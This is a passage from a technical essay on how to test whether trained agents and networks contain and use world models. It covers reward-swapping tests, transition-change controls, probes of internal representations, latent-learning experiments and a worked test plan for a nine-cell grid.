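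An exact forward-backward agent would pass any reward-swapping test whose rewards depend only on states. By the definition used here, it would also contain a world model, though *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the method a simpler alternative to world models. F takes the action as an input, and an observer could recover the transition function from F, as with the 36-row table. This fits Richens and colleagues' theorem. The agent itself still cannot work out the distant effects of a changed link, so it should fail the transition-change control.

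Trained versions fall short of the theorem. The survey notes that they rely on good exploration, and *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) reports that an agent learns from fewer samples if it explores where its predictions are most uncertain. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that training on a fixed set of recorded data can cause extrapolation errors, in which the network assigns wrong values to actions outside the data. Rewards in regions rarely visited during training are therefore a harder test.

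Some goals also can't be written as a sum of rewards, such as spending equal time in two states. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the standard method is generally suboptimal for these goals, because every policy in its family is trained to maximize a sum of rewards. A planner that has the transition function could use that function to plan for these goals too.

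### Habits that respond to the last reward

An agent may also pass by treating the last reward as a signal about what to do next. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues tested a frozen network on the two-step task, and it made the choices that a learner with a model would make. A rule with four cases would have been enough to produce those choices.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated an agent that learns this rule. Their version of the task has the same 80 per cent transitions, from A to X and from B to Y. The currently good state gives a reward 80 per cent of the time, and the other state does so 20 per cent of the time. The "reward-as-cue" agent treats the previous result as part of its present situation, so it distinguishes four situations, such as "rewarded in X" and "unrewarded in Y". Ordinary model-free learning then gives it a value for each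 action in each situation. It learns to choose A after a reward in X or no reward in Y, and B otherwise.

Between swaps, this rule picks the better action 80 per cent of the time and so earns a reward on about 61 per cent of trials. A plain model-free agent earned a reward on 59.4 per cent of trials and a planner on 64.9 per cent. Akam and colleagues also simulated a "latent-state" agent, which keeps a running estimate of which state is currently the good one and uses a fixed rule to choose an action from that estimate. It never predicts where an action might lead, yet it earned as much as the planner, within the margin of error.

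The standard analysis of the task can even make the plain model-free agent look like a planner. It measures whether the agent repeats its choice after each combination of transition and reward. An agent that already strongly prefers the better action is more likely to get a reward through the usual transition and more likely to repeat its choice whatever happens, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. Akam and colleagues confirmed that the false pattern disappears if the analysis also accounts for whether the choice was the better one.

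That correction doesn't detect the reward-as-cue agent, but checking whether trials before the last one affect its choice does. Only the last trial affects this agent's choice, while a planner's choice also reflects earlier trials. The latent-state agent passes this check too, and Akam and colleagues could distinguish it from a planner only by fitting both models to the choices and comparing the fit.

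Changing the task gives more convincing evidence than a finer analysis does. In the experiment in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, the usual and unusual transitions occasionally swap. If A now leads mostly to Y, a reward in X is a reason to choose B, so the fixed rule gives the wrong answer. An agent could in principle learn a larger set of rules that also tracks where each action currently leads, but it would then be storing a small piece of the transition function.

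The reversals should occur throughout training. If a network with frozen weights first encounters a reversal during the test, it may fail because it has learned the original transition probabilities too firmly, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had only a habit.

### A library of old policies

Goal-conditioned agents can pass more simply, by reusing a policy they already have. An agent that has trained on many rewards may have learned a separate policy for each one, and may respond to a new reward by following the policy for the most similar old one. Suppose the robot has trained on every target cell except B3. Its route from A1 to C3 runs along the top and down the right-hand side, so it reaches B3 in three moves, the fewest possible. If the robot follows its policy for C3 when given the goal B3, it gets a perfect score from that start without knowing where any move leads.

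Experimenters usually run the old policy on the new reward as a precaution. When the agent has learned a library of policies in training, they should score every one of them on each test reward and keep only the rewards on which the best policy does badly. Suppose the robot has trained on all nine targets and must now get from B1 to B3 with a heavy penalty for touching the ice. The policy for B3 goes straight across the ice. The policies for A3 and C3 may avoid it, but they stop one cell short of B3, so the robot has to find a route it has never taken as a whole.

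A robot that can combine policies could still solve this by going to C3 first and then to B3. But to choose C3 as a stopping point, it needs to know that the route there avoids the ice and that B3 can be reached from there. This is knowledge of its policies' outcomes, though not necessarily of the outcomes of single moves. The transition-change control also helps here, because changing one cell makes every stored policy that passes through it out of date at once.

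Forward-backward agents closely resemble such a library. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an implementation in which the network takes z as an input, much as a goal-conditioned agent takes a goal. An experimenter can distinguish general knowledge from a set of memorised responses by directly measuring how well the agent does for values of z far from those it met in training.

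### Knowing which states are alike

When the test involves retraining, an agent may learn the new reward quickly because it already knows which differences between states it can ignore. Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020), in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*, study this kind of knowledge. In one of their examples, an agent on a three-by-three grid is rewarded only for moving from the middle column into the right-hand one. The row doesn't affect the reward, so the agent can merge the three cells in each column and treat the grid as three states in a line. Any sequence of moves produces the same rewards on this line as on the full grid.

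They call a grouping like this reward-predictive. A cruder grouping would merge all nine cells into one, because moving right is the best action everywhere. The agent would still earn the maximum reward, but it could no longer predict when the reward would come. Lehnert and colleagues report that reward-predictive groupings help an agent in new tasks where both the rewards and the transitions are different, while groupings that serve only to maximise reward do not.

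The agent carries only the list of which states belong together from one task to the next. It has to learn the new transitions and rewards, but with three groups of states and four actions, it has 12 state-action pairs to learn about instead of 36. It could therefore relearn faster than a new agent without having any information about where a particular action leads.

To expose this, the experimenter can keep the grid the same and move the reward to the bottom row. The old grouping is then useless because it merges cells at different distances from the reward, whereas an agent that knows the transition function can still use all of that knowledge. The reverse test swaps the effects of "left" and "right" while keeping the column as the only part of the position that matters. The old grouping still helps, but an agent that relies on the old transition function will at first go the wrong way.

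## How an agent can fail while holding the knowledge

A reward-swapping test can also make an agent seem to know less than it does. Suppose the robot's network contains the whole transition function of the nine-cell floor, yet the robot goes the wrong way when the reward moves. It may be unable to interpret the new goal, perhaps because every goal in training specified one cell and this one specifies two. It may interpret the goal correctly but make mistakes when combining several moves into a route. Or training may never have led the network to use its stored knowledge for goals of this kind.

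These faults should produce different patterns of failure. A robot that can't interpret the goal will fail even when a single move would achieve it. A robot that plans poorly will succeed when the goal is nearby and do worse as the distance grows. If the connection is missing, the robot will handle the same kind of goal elsewhere on the floor and fail only where success depends on facts it never had to use in training.

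Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to control a simulated arm, and it held knowledge it did not use. It had practised only four fingertip positions, yet the model extracted from its values was good enough to plan for joint speeds, a position twice as far out, and a pair of joint angles. The values themselves were poor, with a normalised error of 0.57, compared with 0.00012 for the extracted model. One possible reason is that the Bellman equation still holds away from the goal if every value is too high by the same factor.

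A separate algorithm did that planning. The agent's own goals specified only fingertip positions, so it presumably could not be given a joint speed as a goal. Its failure at such a goal would not be evidence of what it had or hadn't learned about the arm. Letcher and colleagues found something similar in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Although they trained one agent to reach four positions and another to reach four speeds, the models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

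### Objects passed but never sought

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) adapted the rat maze for a neural network. Each maze was a grid of small rooms joined by doors, with 20 objects scattered through it. The agent saw only the five-by-five block of squares around it. In training, 15 of the objects served as targets, and the agent passed the other five many times on its way to those targets. The five held-out objects differed from maze to maze, so the agent could learn in other mazes what a request for each object meant. The agent is therefore unlikely to have failed because it couldn't interpret the goal.

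The researchers trained one version of the agent with rewards in 3,072 mazes, which it saw as images. They trained the other to imitate optimal routes through 100 mazes drawn in text characters. Both versions reached the held-out objects much less often than they reached the usual targets from new starting points. Even their successes on held-out objects are weak evidence of knowledge, because an agent can find an object by wandering until the object comes into view.

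The researchers then gave the agent records of its past episodes, including at least one that contained the information it needed. This significantly raised success on the held-out objects in both versions, though it stayed well below success on the usual targets. The researchers helped the agent a lot by choosing the episodes. For the imitation agent, they selected routes through the same maze that included the target object and began near the agent's current position.

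Whether retrieval helped also depended on how the agent had trained. The reward-trained agent normally had five targets in a row in the same maze, which gave it practice at using what it had seen earlier in the episode. When each training episode had only one target, the agent failed on the held-out objects even with retrieval. It also did badly when trained on only 100 mazes.

These gains show that the past episodes contained the missing information, but the network's weights may not have. The reward-trained agent had to reconstruct its observations as part of its training, so it couldn't ignore the objects it passed. But a network can reconstruct an object in front of it without storing the object's location in the maze. The agent may have failed because it never stored the locations of the held-out objects, rather than because it couldn't use them. A probe for those locations, tested on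 objects and mazes left out of the probe's training, would help decide between these explanations.

One of Lampinen and colleagues' text experiments shows that a network can hold knowledge and fail to apply it. The network was a transformer that, unlike a reinforcement learning agent, learned to predict text and received no reward. It was trained on 4,096 codebooks, each of which paired 40 symbols with their codes. The training text defined every codebook in full, but for some codebooks it contained no messages encoded with certain pairs. The transformer could recite these codebooks, including the unused pairs. It could also encode with the unused pairs when the codebook was in its input, but its success rate was close to zero when it had to do so from memory. Retrieval largely solved the problem if training had included documents that contained both a definition and an encoded message. Without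 such documents, the success rate with retrieval was about 6 per cent.

*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that language models do show latent learning, improving while they explore without reward and improving further once rewards arrive. The two findings are compatible, since an agent that has explored could fail its first attempt at a new goal and still learn that goal faster. Lampinen and colleagues also found that a network without retrieval can do fairly well by guessing when related facts are similar enough. In a maze, an agent might reach a held-out object just because similar objects tend to be nearby, so experimenters should place the objects at random.

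### Learning many small tasks

Retraining is another way to test whether a network uses what it has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fit a network to many small new tasks and examined how it extrapolated from each one. They trained all their networks to predict the next item in a sequence, without using rewards.

On the nine-cell floor, the method would start with a network that has learned to predict the robot's sequences of moves. A researcher tosses a coin for each cell and labels each sequence with the result for the cell where it ends. The researcher trains a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, then collects its predictions for new ones. From A1, "east, south" and "south, east" both end in B2, so a network that extrapolates from the robot's position should give them the same label. The researcher repeats this with 100 sets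 of coin tosses. One score measures how consistently the predictions match for sequences that end in the same cell, and another measures how well they separate sequences that end in different cells. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the network does no better than an uninformative one.

Vafa and colleagues use "world model" to mean the rule that assigns each sequence to a state, so their scores concern the present state. The scores also give indirect evidence about the transition function, because working out where a list of moves ends requires information about what each move does.

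In their main experiment, a transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. The researchers trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They found five different formulas for five samples of solar systems, none close to Newton's law. One depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search found Newton's law every time.

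The results were also mixed on a line of five positions, where every network's top prediction was always a legal move. A recurrent network called an LSTM scored 0.78 for treating the same position alike and 0.92 for telling positions apart, but a transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68. In Othello, training on games didn't improve either score for the transformer. It scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling boards apart, while an untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84. The networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves, and a network can predict legal moves without telling such boards apart.

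This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' success in reading the board from Othello-GPT with a probe. A probe learns to find the board from thousands of examples, whereas Vafa and colleagues' networks had to use the board without any instruction to do so. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the board is missing from the network, because with only 100 examples a network may fit some simpler cue instead. The scores are still useful in practice, because networks with better scores were also better at learning new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which player had more pieces.

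To adapt the method to an agent trained by reward, an experimenter could replace the coin tosses with random rewards. Each copy of the robot would train briefly on a different reward, starting from only a few cells. The experimenter would then compare each copy's choices from the other cells with those of a planner that has the true transition function and the same reward as that copy.

### Probes and choices in the same network

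Several studies from 2026 compare what a network represents with what it does. They used language models or robot-control models, and none trained an agent by reward on the task being tested.

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) prompted three language models to navigate five-by-five grids while seeing only the four neighbouring cells at each step. The models reached the goal on 13 to 58 per cent of the maps and often went back and forth between the same cells. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict how far each possible move would leave the agent from the goal, given the part of the map it had seen so far. They compared the move that the probe predicted would end closest to the goal with the move the model chose at that step.

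In 34 to 58 per cent of these decisions, depending on the model, the probe was right and the model chose a worse move. The model was right and the probe wrong in at most 1.8 per cent. The probe also did well when an obstacle required a detour, which made the straight-line distance misleading. In a simulated online shop, only the probe was right in 40 to 44 per cent of cases, and only the model was right in 8 to 13 per cent.

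Luo and colleagues then edited the activations to make the models choose the moves that the probe favoured. Edits along the probe's direction had little effect. Edits based on natural differences between activations shifted the models' choices more reliably. To find these differences, the researchers compared matched grids in which one cell was either open or blocked, and learned how the activations changed as the values of the moves changed. In the shop, edits of this kind raised the largest model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

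The probe had been trained on the right answers, which may explain some of its advantage over the model. The edits improved the models' own choices, which is better evidence that the models held useful information they weren't using. But that information was about the value of moves on a map in the prompt, so these experiments don't show that the models had stored a transition function.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used probes to look for another cause of failure, a mistaken picture of the present state. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, one of the three models Luo and colleagues tested, and it could see the whole grid. Its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers swapped the start and the goal, or reflected or rotated the grid, but it got worse on larger and more cluttered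 grids, as one would expect of an imperfect planner.

The agent also reacted to objects irrelevant to its goal. When the grid contained a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers' probes recovered only a rough map, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with that map. A move that looks like bad planning on the true grid may therefore be sensible on the grid the agent represents, so experimenters should score moves against both.

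Two studies found similar gaps in robot-control models, which learn mainly by imitating demonstrations. In *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), probes identified the object named in the robot's instructions almost perfectly, although the robots didn't reliably go to that object. The probes read the network's representation of the instruction's words, where the object's name is easy to find. The result shows that the name wasn't lost there, but it doesn't show whether the information reached the part of the network that controls movement.

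*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) trained probes to predict from a robot model's activations how well an attempt would turn out. The probes still worked when they compared attempts at the same task at the same point in time. Using a probe to choose among several possible actions made the robot more successful at pushing a plate and placing a bottle in a wine rack, but hardly helped with a drawer. Training the probe on known outcomes may have supplied part of what the robot lacked, as with Luo and colleagues' probe.

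### Combining the two results

A reward-swapping test and a probe for the effects of moves can agree or disagree in four ways:

| Reward test | Probe | What the result supports | Best alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Finds the transitions | The agent has a world model and may use it | The agent passes by other means, such as a successor table, and doesn't use what the probe finds |
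| Pass | Finds nothing | The agent manages without a world model | The model is in a form the probe can't read |
| Fail | Finds the transitions | The agent has a world model but doesn't apply it to this goal | The probe learned the transitions from its own training data |
| Fail | Finds nothing | The agent has no world model of this part of the environment | The agent misread the goal, and the probe looked in the wrong place |

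When an agent fails a reward test but a probe succeeds, the probe may have learned the knowledge in its own training instead of finding it in the agent. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives an example from a maze for a simulated four-legged robot. Probes for the distance to a goal scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on a learned representation of the goal, but they did just as well on a random one and on the goal's two coordinates. Like the earlier probe for the outer wall, these probes could learn the layout from their labels. The paper avoids this by calculating distances from the representation with a fixed formula, which needs no training. Luo and colleagues avoided it by testing their probe on maps it hadn't trained on.

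### A test plan for the nine-cell floor

The same problem affects a probe for the ice. If moves off the ice succeed 80 per cent of the time in every recording, a probe can learn that figure from its labels without using the robot's network. So the chance of success has to vary between recordings, and the robot needs a memory to keep track of it.

In this plan, the experimenter begins each episode by choosing a new chance p, between 0.1 and 0.9, of getting off the ice. The robot makes 50 moves from B2, and the experimenter puts it back there after each success. The robot then goes to its starting cell and receives a goal as nine rewards, one for each cell. Any positive reward ends the attempt.

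The robot is a Q-learning network. Its training includes many combinations of rewards and penalties, but none for which the best choice depends on p. Some training attempts start on the ice, where slipping delays the reward, so accurate values depend on p. Training therefore favors storing p, even though none of the network's choices required it. A comparison robot with the same network is also trained on choices that depend on p, but not on the ones in the test.

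For the test, the experimenter freezes the weights, starts the robot in A1, and places a reward of 1 in B3, a penalty of 1 in A3 and a smaller reward x in B1. The robot can go south and collect x at once, or go east and cross the ice from A2. The penalty rules out the safe route through A3. Crossing is worth 0.81 × p / (0.1 + 0.9p), so a competent robot should switch from east to south when x rises above that value. In a second version, the robot starts in A2, next to the ice, and the smaller reward is in A1.

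| Chance of getting off the ice | Switch when starting in A1 | Switch when starting in A2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | x = 0.43 | x = 0.47 |
| 0.5 | x = 0.74 | x = 0.82 |
| 0.9 | x = 0.80 | x = 0.89 |

The reward-swapping test uses p = 0.5, and the transition-change control varies p. The robot experiences the new ice only in B2, two moves from A1. Fifty tries give only a rough estimate of p, so the experimenter should average the switching points over many episodes.

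The experimenter also needs to know that the robot can interpret goals of this kind. With a reward of 1 in A3, a penalty in B2 and a reward of x in B1, the ice doesn't matter, and a robot starting in A1 should switch from A3 to B1 when x rises above 0.9. If it doesn't, its other failures are not evidence about its model. If it adjusts to the ice when it starts in A2 but not when it starts in A1, it probably has trouble combining moves.

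The probe reads the robot's memory after the 50 moves and predicts p. Always guessing the middle value would give a typical error of 0.23, and the limited number of tries makes an error of up to about 0.07 unavoidable. For comparison, the experimenter trains another probe on an untrained copy of the network.

The experimenter should decide in advance what counts as failure:

- **Reward test:** at p = 0.5, the robot starting in A1 switches more than 0.05 away from 0.74.
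- **Control:** the switching point from A1 moves by less than 0.1 between p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, when it should move by 0.37.
- **Probe:** its error is above 0.12, or no lower than for the untrained network.

If the robot interprets the goals correctly but fails all three, while the comparison robot passes them, this is evidence against the robot having stored p. If the comparison robot fails too, the network or its training may be inadequate, and the experiment is inconclusive. If only the probe succeeds, the robot has stored p but doesn't use it for these goals. A robot that passes the reward test but fails the control may have learned what the ice is like on average without keeping track of the current episode.

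If the robot passes the control but the probe fails, the probe must have missed information that the robot's memory contains. The robot can learn p only from its 50 moves on the ice, so the information that changes its choices must be in its memory. The plan tests only this part of the transition function. The results of the other moves never change, so they can be built into the weights, and the experimenter would have to vary them too before a probe could test for them in the same way.

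When the probe succeeds, the experimenter can copy the memory between episodes to check whether it affects the robot's choices. If a memory from an episode with p = 0.1 replaces one from an episode with p = 0.9, a robot that uses the stored value should start switching at about 0.43 instead of 0.80. If the comparison robot does this and the first one doesn't, both have stored the information but only the comparison robot uses it to choose.
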